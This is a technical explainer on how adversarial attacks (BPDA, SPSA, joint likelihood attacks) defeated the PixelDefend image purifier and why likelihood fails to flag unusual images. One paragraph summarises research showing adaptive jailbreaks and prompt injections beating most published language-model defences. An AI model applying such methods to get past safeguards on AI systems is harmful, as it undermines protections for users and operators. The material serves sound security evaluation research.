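Algorithm 1 also helps the attacker because raising a received value never lowers the purified value at that position, provided the earlier purified values stay the same (ties aside). Raising the received value shifts the window up, which removes candidates at the bottom and adds new ones at the top. If the previous choice is still in the window, only a new, higher value can replace it. If it has dropped out, every remaining candidate is higher.

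So the identity never has the wrong sign for a colour value's direct effect on its own purified version. At worst, the purifier erases the change, as it did with pixel a. An erased change does little to weaken the attack, because the L-infinity limit applies to each colour value separately, and changing a leaves just as much room to change b.

The identity approximation can still introduce errors because it ignores how changing one value alters the PixelCNN's predictions for later ones. There is no proof that these errors stay small. Athalye and colleagues justify the approximation empirically, since following its imperfect gradients over many steps still leads to an adversarial example.

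### Why the forward pass needs the real purifier

If the attacker also replaces the purifier with the identity on the forward pass, the gradient is the classifier's gradient at the unpurified image, which makes this the same as the oblivious attack. This probably explains why Athalye and colleagues failed when they replaced the purifier on both passes.

Athalye and colleagues' phrase "completely ineffective" is hard to reconcile with the results of Song and colleagues, whose oblivious FGSM images often fooled the defended ResNet. Athalye and colleagues give no figure for their own version of the attack. They may have meant that it did no better than the attacks Song and colleagues had already tried.

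### The 9% result

Athalye and colleagues attacked the whole CIFAR-10 test set and counted any wrong label as a success. Their budget was 0.031, or about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. They used a wide ResNet, which has more channels in each layer, and had trained it normally to 95% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy with PixelDefend was 9% under the BPDA attack, compared with the 46% that Song and colleagues had reported for their own ResNet.

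The two figures come from different systems. The original classifier was a 62-layer ResNet with 92% accuracy. The purifier used in the attack was also a reimplementation, built on a PixelCNN++ because a trained one was available. Athalye and colleagues converted its mixture of logistic curves into 256 probabilities for each colour value, the form Algorithm 1 requires. They do not give the defence radius in their description of the attack.

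These differences probably don't explain a 37-point gap. Song and colleagues started from the PixelCNN++ code, so the purifiers differed mainly in the output layer, and PixelCNN++ is if anything the slightly better density model. Athalye and colleagues also say in their conference slides that they first reproduced the original claims against the weaker attacks. If their version of PixelDefend resisted those attacks about as well as the original did, the new attack is the most likely reason for the drop.

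The fall from 95% to 9% overstates what the attack achieved, because 95% is the accuracy of the classifier without purification. Purification lowered accuracy on clean images by about seven points in the original experiments, so the defended system probably started below 90%.

The defended system still labelled 9% of the attacked images correctly, or about 900 of 10,000. A fully successful attack would reduce accuracy to 0%, not to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, because the attacker needs only one wrong label per image. The undefended ResNet in the original experiments did fall to 0% at this budget. Some of the 900 images may have had no adversarial version within the budget, or the approximate gradients may have missed it. Athalye and colleagues nevertheless count PixelDefend among the six defences that they circumvented completely.

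Adversarial examples for the combined system are not hard to find, since an approximate gradient was enough for about nine images in ten. *Hilbert-based Generative Defense for Adversarial Examples*, which proposes a later purifier, accepts that BPDA broke PixelDefend.

### Adding adversarial training

The robust-ml register of defences lists PixelDefend's claim as 70%, its best result when combined with adversarial training, and lists 46% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. On those figures, adding purification to adversarial training looks like a large improvement.

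Athalye and colleagues tested this with a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy without a purifier. Adding PixelDefend gave "no additional robustness", though they do not report the accuracy of the combination.

If an attacker designs a perturbation against the classifier alone, an adversarially trained network may well tolerate what remains of it after purification. An adaptive attacker, however, looks for a perturbation that still affects the classifier after purification, and then only the network's own tolerance protects the system.

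Athalye and colleagues did not attack the exact version that produced the 70% figure, but there is little reason to expect it to do better. Without a purifier, its FGSM-trained ResNet scored 0% against the strongest attacks, so the ResNet would contribute much less robustness than the network they tested.

Adding a defence to adversarial training can make a network less robust. The accuracy of a network that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding fell to 30% under BPDA, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training with a weak attack, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later found the same problem in many combined defences.

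### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

PixelDefend is one of seven defences, out of nine in the ICLR 2018 case study, that Athalye and colleagues found to rely on obfuscated gradients. They distinguish three causes and propose a remedy for each:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | An operation has no derivative, or a misleading one | BPDA |
| Stochastic gradients | The defence uses randomness, so one gradient is unreliable | Average the gradient over many random draws |
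| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The computation is too deep | Reparameterisation |

PixelDefend involves no randomness, but it has both shattered gradients and vanishing or exploding gradients. BPDA is designed for shattered gradients, but here it dealt with both problems, because replacing the purification step with the identity function on the backward pass removes both the hard choice of each pixel value and the long chain of computations.

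Reparameterisation would have been awkward because it requires a differentiable way to generate images that the purifier leaves unchanged, so that the attacker can search among those images and ignore the purifier. But PixelDefend often changes even its own outputs. In the two-pixel example, purifying the image repeatedly moves b from 140 to 124, then 108, and finally 100, because each pass centres a new window on the last result.

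BPDA works less well on some purifiers. Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from a generative network, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST under a BPDA attack. Athalye and colleagues count it as the defence they only partially broke.

They also list five warning signs that a defence may be obfuscating gradients. The published PixelDefend results provide at least some evidence on four of them:

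| Warning sign | PixelDefend with an ordinary ResNet |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | CIFAR-10, budget 16: 24% under FGSM, 25% under BIM. Fashion MNIST, budget 25: 74% and 76% |
| An attack with less access beats one with more | CIFAR-10, budget 8: 46% under FGSM on the bare classifier, about 85% under the unrolled attack |
| An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images | No result: the largest budgets were 16 and 25 |
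| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | CIFAR-10, budget 8: 83% with one random draw per image, 85% on clean images |
| A larger budget does not help the attacker | CIFAR-10, budgets 2, 8 and 16: 78% each time under CW, but 73%, 46% and 24% under FGSM |

The clearest sign that the unrolled attack was weak is that it did worse than FGSM. An attacker with full access to a system can always ignore part of it, so the unrolled attack should have done at least as well.

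The other patterns are weaker evidence. The warning signs are meant for attacks on the whole system, but FGSM, BIM and CW targeted the classifier alone, so their results partly reflect how well the adversarial images survived purification. The two-point drop under random noise is smaller than the unexplained variation in the clean results. A proper test would draw 100,000 or more random points around each image.

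The signs indicate that an evaluation may be flawed, but an evaluation without them can still be too weak. Athalye and colleagues concede that their list may not cover every case.

### What later evaluations changed

Song and colleagues deserve some credit for attempting an attack on the whole system. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences came with an adaptive evaluation in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had such an evaluation, they reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed.

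Tramèr and colleagues found that defenders often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. BPDA can be misused in this way. They write that the identity is often an effective approximation for a layer that removes noise from the input, but a new purifier could withstand an attack that uses the identity and fail against one that uses a better approximation. They recommend attacking the full defence, or a function close to it, with as simple an attack as possible, and trying different optimisers when one gets stuck.

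Athalye and colleagues said in a conference talk that the aim of an evaluation is "to FAIL to show the defense is WRONG". By this standard, the unrolled attack on PixelDefend was a reason to look for a better attack. Faulty tools can also make a defense look stronger than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that robustness guarantees may be invalid if the attacks behind them are ineffective, and it introduces AttackBench, a benchmark for comparing attack implementations.

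Public leaderboards were stricter and excluded defences that are hard to evaluate. RobustBench, which ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and contain no optimisation loop, according to its description on ecosyste.ms. The description explains that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. PixelDefend uses no randomness, but its gradients are mostly zero and it searches for a more probable image in a loop, so it would probably not qualify. These rules make the rankings more reliable, but exclusion does not show that a defence is weak.

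Defences for language models have had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, which hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, often using fixed lists of known attacks. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, which marks trusted text with special symbols, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with tailored ones.

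Nasr and colleagues also reject long computing times as evidence of security. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics cards can break in 24 hours is not secure by the standard of cryptography, which requires that an attack need more computation than current technology can provide. The 10 hours that Song and colleagues spent on 100 images are far below that standard.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each one needs tuning to a particular defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving language-model agents the papers and code of published defences and asking them to write working attacks. The best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations. Another agent broke 75% of 24 simplified teaching versions but only 13% of the real ones. These scores date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to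 what current models can do.

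## An attack that used no gradients

BPDA depends on a guess about the purifier's derivative. Uesato and colleagues attacked PixelDefend without using derivatives of the purifier or the classifier. They submitted slightly different versions of an image to the combined system and used the changes in the final scores to decide how to change the image next. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8, the defended system correctly classified 75% of FGSM images made for the classifier alone, but only about 10% of the images from this attack.

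The four researchers worked at DeepMind, and one of them, Aäron van den Oord, had led the original work on the PixelCNN. Uesato and colleagues were finishing their manuscript when Athalye and colleagues published similar conclusions. Both teams presented their papers in 2018 at the machine-learning conference ICML.

### Obscurity

Obscurity is a system's worst-case loss minus its loss under a given attack. Uesato and colleagues call the worst-case loss, averaged over images, the true adversarial risk. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, both average losses are error rates. The true risk is infeasible to compute exactly, but any attack gives a lower bound on it. PixelDefend's error rate was 25% on the transferred FGSM images and about 90% under the new attack, so its obscurity to transferred FGSM was at least about 65 percentage points.

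Obscurity depends on the attack as well as the model. Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if some efficient attack comes close to finding its worst errors. Transparency lets the defender measure the risk before deploying the model. It also makes adversarial training practical, because that training needs a fast supply of adversarial examples.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs

The attack uses simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a general optimisation method from 1992. It tries to lower the margin m(x), which is the system's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. A negative margin means that the system gets the image wrong. Each step of the attack works as follows:

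1. Draw n random directions. Each direction v contains +1 or −1 for every colour value.
2. For each direction, run the whole system on x + δv and x − δv, where δ is a small distance, and record both margins.
3. Estimate the gradient for each colour value i as gᵢ = [m(x + δv) − m(x − δv)] / (2δvᵢ).
4. Average the n estimates and move the image in the opposite direction to the average.
5. Project the result back into the budget by clipping each colour value.

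The two-pixel ship image from the previous section shows how this works. The submitted image is (100, 140), and the purifier changes it to (100, 124). "Frog" is the closest wrong label, with a score of −5, and "ship" always scores 0, so the margin is 5. Suppose δ is 2 and the attacker draws the directions (+1, −1) and (+1, +1):

| Direction | Submitted image | Purified image | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
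| Forwards along (+1, −1) | (102, 138) | (100, 122) | 3 |
| Backwards along (+1, −1) | (98, 142) | (100, 126) | 7 |
| Forwards along (+1, +1) | (102, 142) | (100, 126) | 7 |
| Backwards along (+1, +1) | (98, 138) | (100, 122) | 3 |

For the first direction, the difference is (3 − 7)/4 = −1, which gives an estimated gradient of (−1, +1). The second direction gives (+1, +1). The two estimates average to (0, 1), the exact gradient here. The purifier erases changes to the first pixel, and lowering the second pixel reduces the margin.

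With a step size of 4, the attack moves the second pixel to 136 and then to 132. The purified image is now (100, 116), "frog" scores 3, and the system gives the wrong label. A third step would take the pixel to 128, but the budget is 8, so the projection would return it to 132.

BPDA also needed two steps on this image, but it changed both pixels because it treated the purifier as if it preserved both changes. SPSA measures the purifier's actual effect, but needs four purifications per step instead of one.

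#### Why the attack needs many directions

A single direction gives a poor estimate because every colour value changes at once. In the example, judging by the first direction alone, the first pixel would seem to matter as much as the second. Averaging over several directions cancels these false effects.

A rough calculation shows how much averaging a CIFAR-10 image needs. Suppose the margin is nearly linear over a distance of δ and all 3,072 colour values affect it equally strongly. After averaging over n directions, the error in each estimated derivative has a standard deviation of √(3,071/n) times the derivative's true size. With 128 directions, that is 4.9 times the true size, and about 58% of the estimates have the right sign. With 8,192 directions, it falls to 0.6 times, and about 95% of the signs are right. Even the noisier estimate can work over many steps, because slightly more values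 move in the harmful direction than in the harmless one.

SPSA compares images a finite distance apart, so it can also detect jumps in the purifier's output that an exact derivative misses.

### The test on PixelDefend

Uesato and colleagues started each attack at a random point within the budget and ran it for at most 100 steps. They stopped early if the margin fell below −5, well past misclassification. The batch size was 8,192, and both δ and the learning rate were 0.01. They used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each colour value using its recent gradients.

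The value of 0.01 makes sense if colours run from 0 to 1, as they do in Torchattacks, a later library that includes this attack. That is about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. If 0.01 were on the larger scale, 100 steps would move a colour value by only about 1, far short of the budget of 8.

The researchers used 1,000 test images for most defences in the paper but could use only 100 for PixelDefend, so the 10% accuracy figure is imprecise. A result of 10 correct labels out of 100 is consistent with a true rate between about 5% and 17%. The paper's text gives the accuracy as 10%, while its summary of results lists it as below 10%.

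The purifier was the gradient-based version described earlier, with the same defence radius of 16 that Song and colleagues used. The experiment therefore tested the idea of purifying images with a PixelCNN, not the exact greedy algorithm.

This version was no easier to fool with transferred images than the original. It scored 75% against FGSM, compared with the 46% that Song and colleagues measured for their ResNet and 62% for their VGG. Uesato and colleagues seem to have used a VGG-like classifier with 94.5% accuracy on clean images. The classifier and the purifier may each account for part of the difference.

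Carlini and colleagues write that gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones, and they treat the reverse as strong evidence that a defence is hiding its gradients. SPSA did do worse on a network with useful gradients, trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. Uesato and colleagues measured an accuracy of 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images. On PixelDefend, SPSA did better than the gradient-based attack. It fooled the system on about nine images in ten, while the unrolled attack by Song and colleagues left every image unchanged.

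The attack needs the system's scores but not its weights, so keeping the PixelCNN and the classifier secret would not stop someone who could submit images freely and see the scores. However, the attacker has to submit thousands of images at each step, which an operator could detect or limit unless the attacker had a private copy of the system.

### Why a slow defence can look robust

SPSA takes a long time against a slow purifier because every evaluation includes a full purification. Torchattacks uses 128 directions by default, which requires 256 evaluations per step. At the 3.6 images per second that Song and colleagues reported for their greedy purifier, one step would take about 71 seconds and 100 steps about two hours. BPDA would take about 28 seconds for 100 steps.

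The attack would be far slower with the batch size of 8,192 that Uesato and colleagues used. Their description of the algorithm defines batch size as the number of directions, each of which requires two evaluations, so a single step would need 16,384 evaluations and take 76 minutes at 3.6 images per second. In CleverHans, the open-source library where they released their code, batch size is the number of images evaluated, so a step would need 8,192 evaluations and take 38 minutes. Their actual times were probably shorter, since gradient-based purification does not run the PixelCNN once per pixel. They also report that attacks in general often finished in fewer than ten steps.

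An evaluator with limited computing time must use fewer images, steps or directions on a slow system, and this can make it look more robust. Uesato and colleagues' tests on an undefended ImageNet classifier show how large the effect can be. They ran SPSA for up to 300 steps at a budget of 2, with different batch sizes:

| Batch size | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|
| 256 | 29% |
| 512 | 21% |
| 2,048 | 2% |
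| 8,192 | 0% |

Suppose someone added a component that made this classifier 32 times slower and did nothing else. An evaluator with the same computing time and number of steps would have to reduce the batch size from 8,192 to 256, and would measure a robust accuracy of 29% instead of 0%. The classifier would be just as easy to fool, but the weaker attack would find fewer of its adversarial examples.

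Uesato and colleagues describe the computation PixelDefend requires as "a form of obscurity" and acknowledge that a longer search might find more adversarial examples. If purification takes twice as long, each attack takes about twice as long, but so does each of the defender's ordinary classifications. The attacker still needs the same number of purifications, so a slower purifier gives the defender no relative advantage.

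Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, measured the running time and robustness of nine defences that do extra computation on each input. The slowest took 518 times as long as its classifier alone. Its developers had reported 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, but Croce and colleagues reduced this to 3.7%. The fastest took twice as long and kept 52%, but the adversarially trained network inside it scored 54% on its own. One purifier that took 176 times as long raised accuracy from 0% to 34%, but its developers had reported 70%.

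The computing time researchers spend on an attack is also a poor measure of how much a successful attack requires. In *Keep It Real* (2025), researchers spent about 2,000 GPU hours on one approach to attacking a diffusion purifier, which included training a network on the purifier's inputs and outputs. They then computed gradients directly through a weaker, nine-step version of the purifier. That attack took 96 GPU hours and reduced accuracy to 14.1%. The weaker target explains some of the difference in computing time, but the choice of method clearly mattered too.

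Better software can further reduce the computing resources an attack needs. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) makes it practical to compute exact gradients through long purification loops by saving only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest. Its developers warn that the approximations used in less demanding attacks may make a defense look more robust than it is.

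#### Weaker versions of the test

Many later evaluations use SPSA as a quick check, with far fewer directions than Uesato and colleagues used. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) calls 128 samples and 100 steps "standard". *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used 16 samples on small greyscale images. SPSA did worse than PGD on most of the models tested there, and the paper concludes that those models did not mask their gradients.

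With so few samples, a failed attack is weak evidence. Under the same assumptions as before, 16 directions would give the right sign for only about 56% of the pixels in a 28-by-28 image. A successful attack is much more informative, and in the 2026 study SPSA did reveal that one type of model was masking its gradients.

### Comparing the two attacks

The two teams used different purifiers, classifiers and attacks, but ended with similar accuracy:

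| | Athalye and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Purifier | Greedy, one colour value at a time | Gradient ascent on all values together |
| Likelihood model | PixelCNN++ converted to 256 probabilities per value | PixelCNN with a logistic mixture |
| Classifier | Wide ResNet | Apparently a VGG-like network |
| Information used by the attack | Classifier's gradient at the purified image | Scores from the whole system |
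| Purifications per step | 1 | 8,192 or 16,384 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 100 |
| Accuracy under attack | 9% | About 10% |

These results agree, which helps explain why the defence failed. The greedy search is not the only cause, since the system that used gradient ascent was about as vulnerable. Nor is the softmax, because Uesato and colleagues replaced it with a smooth likelihood.

The agreement also makes it unlikely that either result came from a faulty copy of the defence. Two separate implementations would both have needed flaws that lowered accuracy to about the same level, and Uesato and colleagues had confirmed that theirs resisted transferred FGSM images. Athalye and colleagues' attack relied on the identity function being a good enough approximation of the purifier, but SPSA does not use that approximation. The low accuracy therefore most plausibly comes from the design both systems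 shared, in which a PixelCNN makes small changes to raise an image's likelihood before an ordinary classifier labels it.

A purifier that found the most probable image in range might do better, as might one with a different density model, but neither team tested these possibilities. PixelDefend's true robust accuracy may also be lower than about 10%, because the two similar figures are upper bounds and a stronger attack might reduce them.

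## Whether low likelihood identifies adversarial images

Uesato and colleagues also attacked PixelDefend's detector, which flags images that the PixelCNN rates as improbable. Song and colleagues had argued that adversarial images lie mainly in low-probability regions "regardless of attack types and targeted models". But their evidence came only from attacks that were not designed to keep the PixelCNN likelihood high.

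### An attack on the classifier and the detector together

Uesato and colleagues first confirmed that the detector works against an oblivious attack. They used a pretrained PixelCNN that averaged 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and attacked the classifier with PGD at a budget of 8. A cut-off of 4.68 bits per dimension flagged 99.7% of attacked images and 1% of clean ones.

They then gave the attack a second goal. The original attack minimised only the margin m(x), which is negative when the classifier is wrong. The new one minimised

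m(x) + λ · NLL(x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ 8

where x₀ is the clean image and NLL(x) is the negative log-likelihood that the PixelCNN assigns to x. The constant λ sets how much the attacker cares about looking probable. Three invented candidates show its effect, with the likelihood measured in bits per dimension:

| Candidate | Margin | Bits per dimension | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 5 | Total, λ = 20 |
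|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 4.9 | **−10** | 14.5 | 88 |
| B | −2 | 2.9 | −2 | **12.5** | 56 |
| C | 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 14 | **53** |

With λ = 0, the attack returns A, which fools the classifier by a wide margin but which the detector would flag. With λ = 5, it returns B, which still fools the classifier and looks like an ordinary photograph. With λ = 20, it returns C, which is very probable but correctly classified, so the attack fails. An attacker can try several values of λ and keep any image that succeeds.

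This attack is also much easier to run than one on the purifier. Scoring an image doesn't require differentiating through a long loop, so ordinary PGD was enough.

At the same cut-off, the detector flagged 0% of the new adversarial images. They were more probable than the clean photographs they came from. The attacker didn't need to go that far, because an average clean image scores 1.66 bits per dimension below the cut-off, so an attack could make it 2^5,100 times less probable without being flagged.

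A standard attack found images that fool two separately trained models, which also counters Song and colleagues' argument that such images should be hard to find. The PixelCNN does not use labels, so it cannot distinguish a probable picture of a ship that the classifier labels "ship" from an equally probable one that the classifier labels "frog".

The original claim is partly true because it says only "mainly". Probabilities sum to one, so at most 2 to the power 9,277 images of CIFAR-10's size can score 3.02 bits per dimension or better. If each value in a photograph can change by up to 8, and few values are near the ends of the scale, there are about 2 to the power 12,557 possible versions. Nearly all of them, harmless or adversarial, are therefore less probable than an average photograph. But an attacker needs only one version and doesn't pick it at random, so this count doesn't show that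 the chosen image will be improbable.

Images from the joint attack could also bypass adaptive PixelDefend, which leaves a CIFAR-10 image unpurified if it scores below 3.2.

Flagging unusually probable images as well as improbable ones would not help much. The attacker could replace the likelihood term with a penalty for deviating from 3.0 bits per dimension, the middle of the normal range.

### House numbers that outscore the training photographs

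Low likelihood also fails to identify some ordinary images that are clearly unlike the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained density models on CIFAR-10 and used them to score images from SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles and no house numbers.

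The numerical results are for Glow, a flow model. A flow converts an image into an array of noise by an invertible function and computes the image's likelihood from that noise:

| Glow trained on | Scored on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN test images | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN test images | 2.057 |
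| Fashion MNIST | Fashion MNIST test images | 2.958 |
| Fashion MNIST | MNIST test images | 1.833 |

Models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihood to SVHN test images than to CIFAR-10 test images, by more than one bit per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted, so the gap was not due to a few outliers. It was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left it almost unchanged. However, a model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

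Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with a PixelCNN that had a softmax output, like PixelDefend's, but they published only histograms for it, not averages. Other researchers later measured the failure with PixelCNN++ using the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random outlier as more suspicious than a random normal image. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With SVHN images as the outliers and CIFAR-10 images as the normal ones, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured 0.083 in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, and Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured 0.095 in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In both cases, the SVHN image received the higher likelihood in more than 90% of pairs.

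PixelDefend's test would therefore give most images of house numbers a high p-value, the least suspicious result. This matters for the covariate-shift hypothesis because a CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct label for a house number.

### Why simple images score well

SVHN's images of house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, and simple images are easier to predict. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) examines this effect in a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. An image gets a high likelihood if the model's best guess for each value is close and the model is confident in that guess. The model predicted the pixels of SVHN images with less error than those of CIFAR-10 images, although it had trained only on CIFAR-10.

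Serrà and colleagues measured an image's simplicity by how small a lossless compressor could make its file. For a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, file size and log-likelihood had a correlation of about −0.95 across twelve datasets. File size alone had an AUROC of 0.077 on SVHN, nearly the same as the PixelCNN++ likelihood. In another test, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under Glow rose at every stage.

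Nalisnick and colleagues give a related explanation based on variance. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less. Suppose a model's density is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For data centred on the peak with variance v, the average log-density is a constant minus v/2, so data with less spread has a higher average. The researchers extended this reasoning to a restricted version of Glow, using an approximation they call crude, and correctly predicted that SVHN would get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. They also found that "graying" images, by moving every pixel value closer to 128, raised the likelihood of both datasets.

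An exact identity shows how a model can fit a dataset badly and still rate it highly. Let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution of the outliers and p the model. The average advantage of normal images is then

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL measures how badly the model fits each distribution, and H is entropy, the number of bits per image that even a perfect model of that distribution would need. The likelihood test works on average only if the total is positive. A poor fit to the outliers raises the total, but their low entropy can lower it by more. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on this decomposition and shows that increasing the outliers' entropy can systematically improve detection. Its experiments cover ten pairs of datasets.

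The Glow results fit this account. The model trained on SVHN encoded house numbers at 2.057 bits per dimension, and the model trained on CIFAR-10 encoded them at 2.389. The CIFAR-10 model therefore used at least 0.33 more bits per dimension than necessary, or about 1,000 more per image, because it was trained on a different dataset. It still assigned house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, because house numbers can be encoded in so few bits.

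Oblivious attacks make an image harder to compress, and PixelDefend's detector responds to that extra complexity. It also responds to the complexity added by random noise, even though such noise does little harm.

### The most probable image is not a typical one

Even with a perfect density model, a high likelihood would not show that an image is normal. In a simplified version of the earlier example, each of an image's 3,072 colour values is drawn independently from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable image is then the grey one, in which every value is 0.

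The squared distance of a draw from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squares, each averaging 1, so it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. The distance itself is therefore almost always within a few units of √3,072, or about 55.4. The chance that a draw lands within half that distance of the centre is below 1 in 10⁴²⁴.

The density at the centre is nevertheless far higher. The log-density falls by half the squared distance, so the centre beats a typical draw by 1,536 natural-log units, or 2,216 bits. That is 0.72 bits per dimension. Almost nothing lands near the centre because there is so little space there: doubling the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2 to the power 3,072. A distribution's typical set is the region where nearly all draws land. Formally, it contains the points whose negative log-probability is close to the entropy:

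| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε

The same thing happens with whole-number data, such as the pixel values a PixelCNN models. If a coin comes up heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 3,072 flips is all heads, at 0.74 bits per flip, but in practice that sequence will never occur. Real sequences contain about 1,843 heads and need about 0.97 bits per flip.

The following year, Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that typicality explains the SVHN result. A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high likelihood to SVHN's images of house numbers but never generates images that resemble them.

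### Density depends on how the data is encoded

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a different objection. An image can be stored in many equivalent ways, and for continuous data the choice affects the density. If an invertible function f re-encodes a point x, its new density is

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

where J is the table of derivatives of f. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together.

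Suppose brightness x runs from 0 to 1 with density 2x, so bright pixels have the higher density. Now store the same pixels as z = x⁴, which loses no information:

| Original brightness | Density of x | Density of z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.78 |

Changing the encoding takes the brighter pixel from four times the density of the darker one to about a sixteenth of it. A detector that flags low density would flag dark pixels under the first encoding and bright pixels under the second.

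Le Lan and Dinh prove that re-encoding the data can give each point almost any density. It can also make the density uniform, so that no point looks unusual. Even if the overall distribution has to stay the same, a re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier. They conclude that density identifies outliers only under some assumption about which encoding is right. Tests for typicality have the same weakness, since every point is typical under a uniform density.

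The objection applies less directly to PixelDefend, because a PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number images, and relabeling them doesn't change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this but point out that someone still has to choose how to divide continuous light into discrete values. If a camera used wider steps for dark tones than for bright ones, each dark value would have more probability. The difference between probable and typical images is therefore a more serious problem for a PixelCNN than this objection.

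### What this means for the purifier

A purifier that maximises likelihood moves its input towards the most probable image, which is unlike a typical photograph. In the coin example, a greedy purifier free to change every flip would turn any sequence into all heads. The equivalent for images is a very plain image. Nalisnick and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 Glow model gave constant images the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension, and Serrà and colleagues report that single-colour images also ranked highest under PixelCNN++.

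The defence radius stops PixelDefend from going anywhere near that far. Its purified FGSM images were still less probable than clean ones, so it does not seem to have overshot the typical range on attacked inputs. A better search might overshoot it, because the most probable image within the radius could be smoother than any real photograph. A more powerful optimiser would therefore not necessarily make the defence stronger.

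Stopping at a typical likelihood would avoid that problem, but the adversarial images from the joint attack already had normal or higher likelihoods. The purifier cannot use the score to detect that these images need repair, and the PixelCNN does not identify which pixels are misleading the classifier.

### Repairing the likelihood test

Several groups have kept the density model and tried to fix the test, mainly to detect images from unfamiliar datasets rather than adversarial ones.

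#### Testing for typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. Their test averages the negative log-likelihoods of a batch of images and compares the result with the average for the training set.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches, all ten-image SVHN batches, and about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. With a PixelCNN trained on Fashion MNIST, it flagged every batch of ten MNIST digits but only 1% of batches from NotMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces, even with 25 images per batch. The test missed most NotMNIST batches because their likelihoods overlapped almost perfectly with those of Fashion MNIST.

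An image can have a typical likelihood and still be unusual in other ways. In the bell-curve example, an array whose values are all exactly 1 or −1 has a squared distance of 3,072 from the centre. Its density is therefore that of an ordinary draw, but no real draw would contain only those two values.

#### Comparing two models

Ren and colleagues suggest that much of an image's likelihood comes from its background. In Fashion MNIST and MNIST, the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood, and digits have more black around them than clothes do. To cancel this effect, they train a second model on images in which they have replaced some of the values at random, typically 10% to 20%. This destroys the objects but preserves the general statistics of the background. The score is the ratio of the two likelihoods:

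LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

Both models predict plain background about equally well, so it contributes little to the difference. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for MNIST against Fashion MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for SVHN against CIFAR-10.

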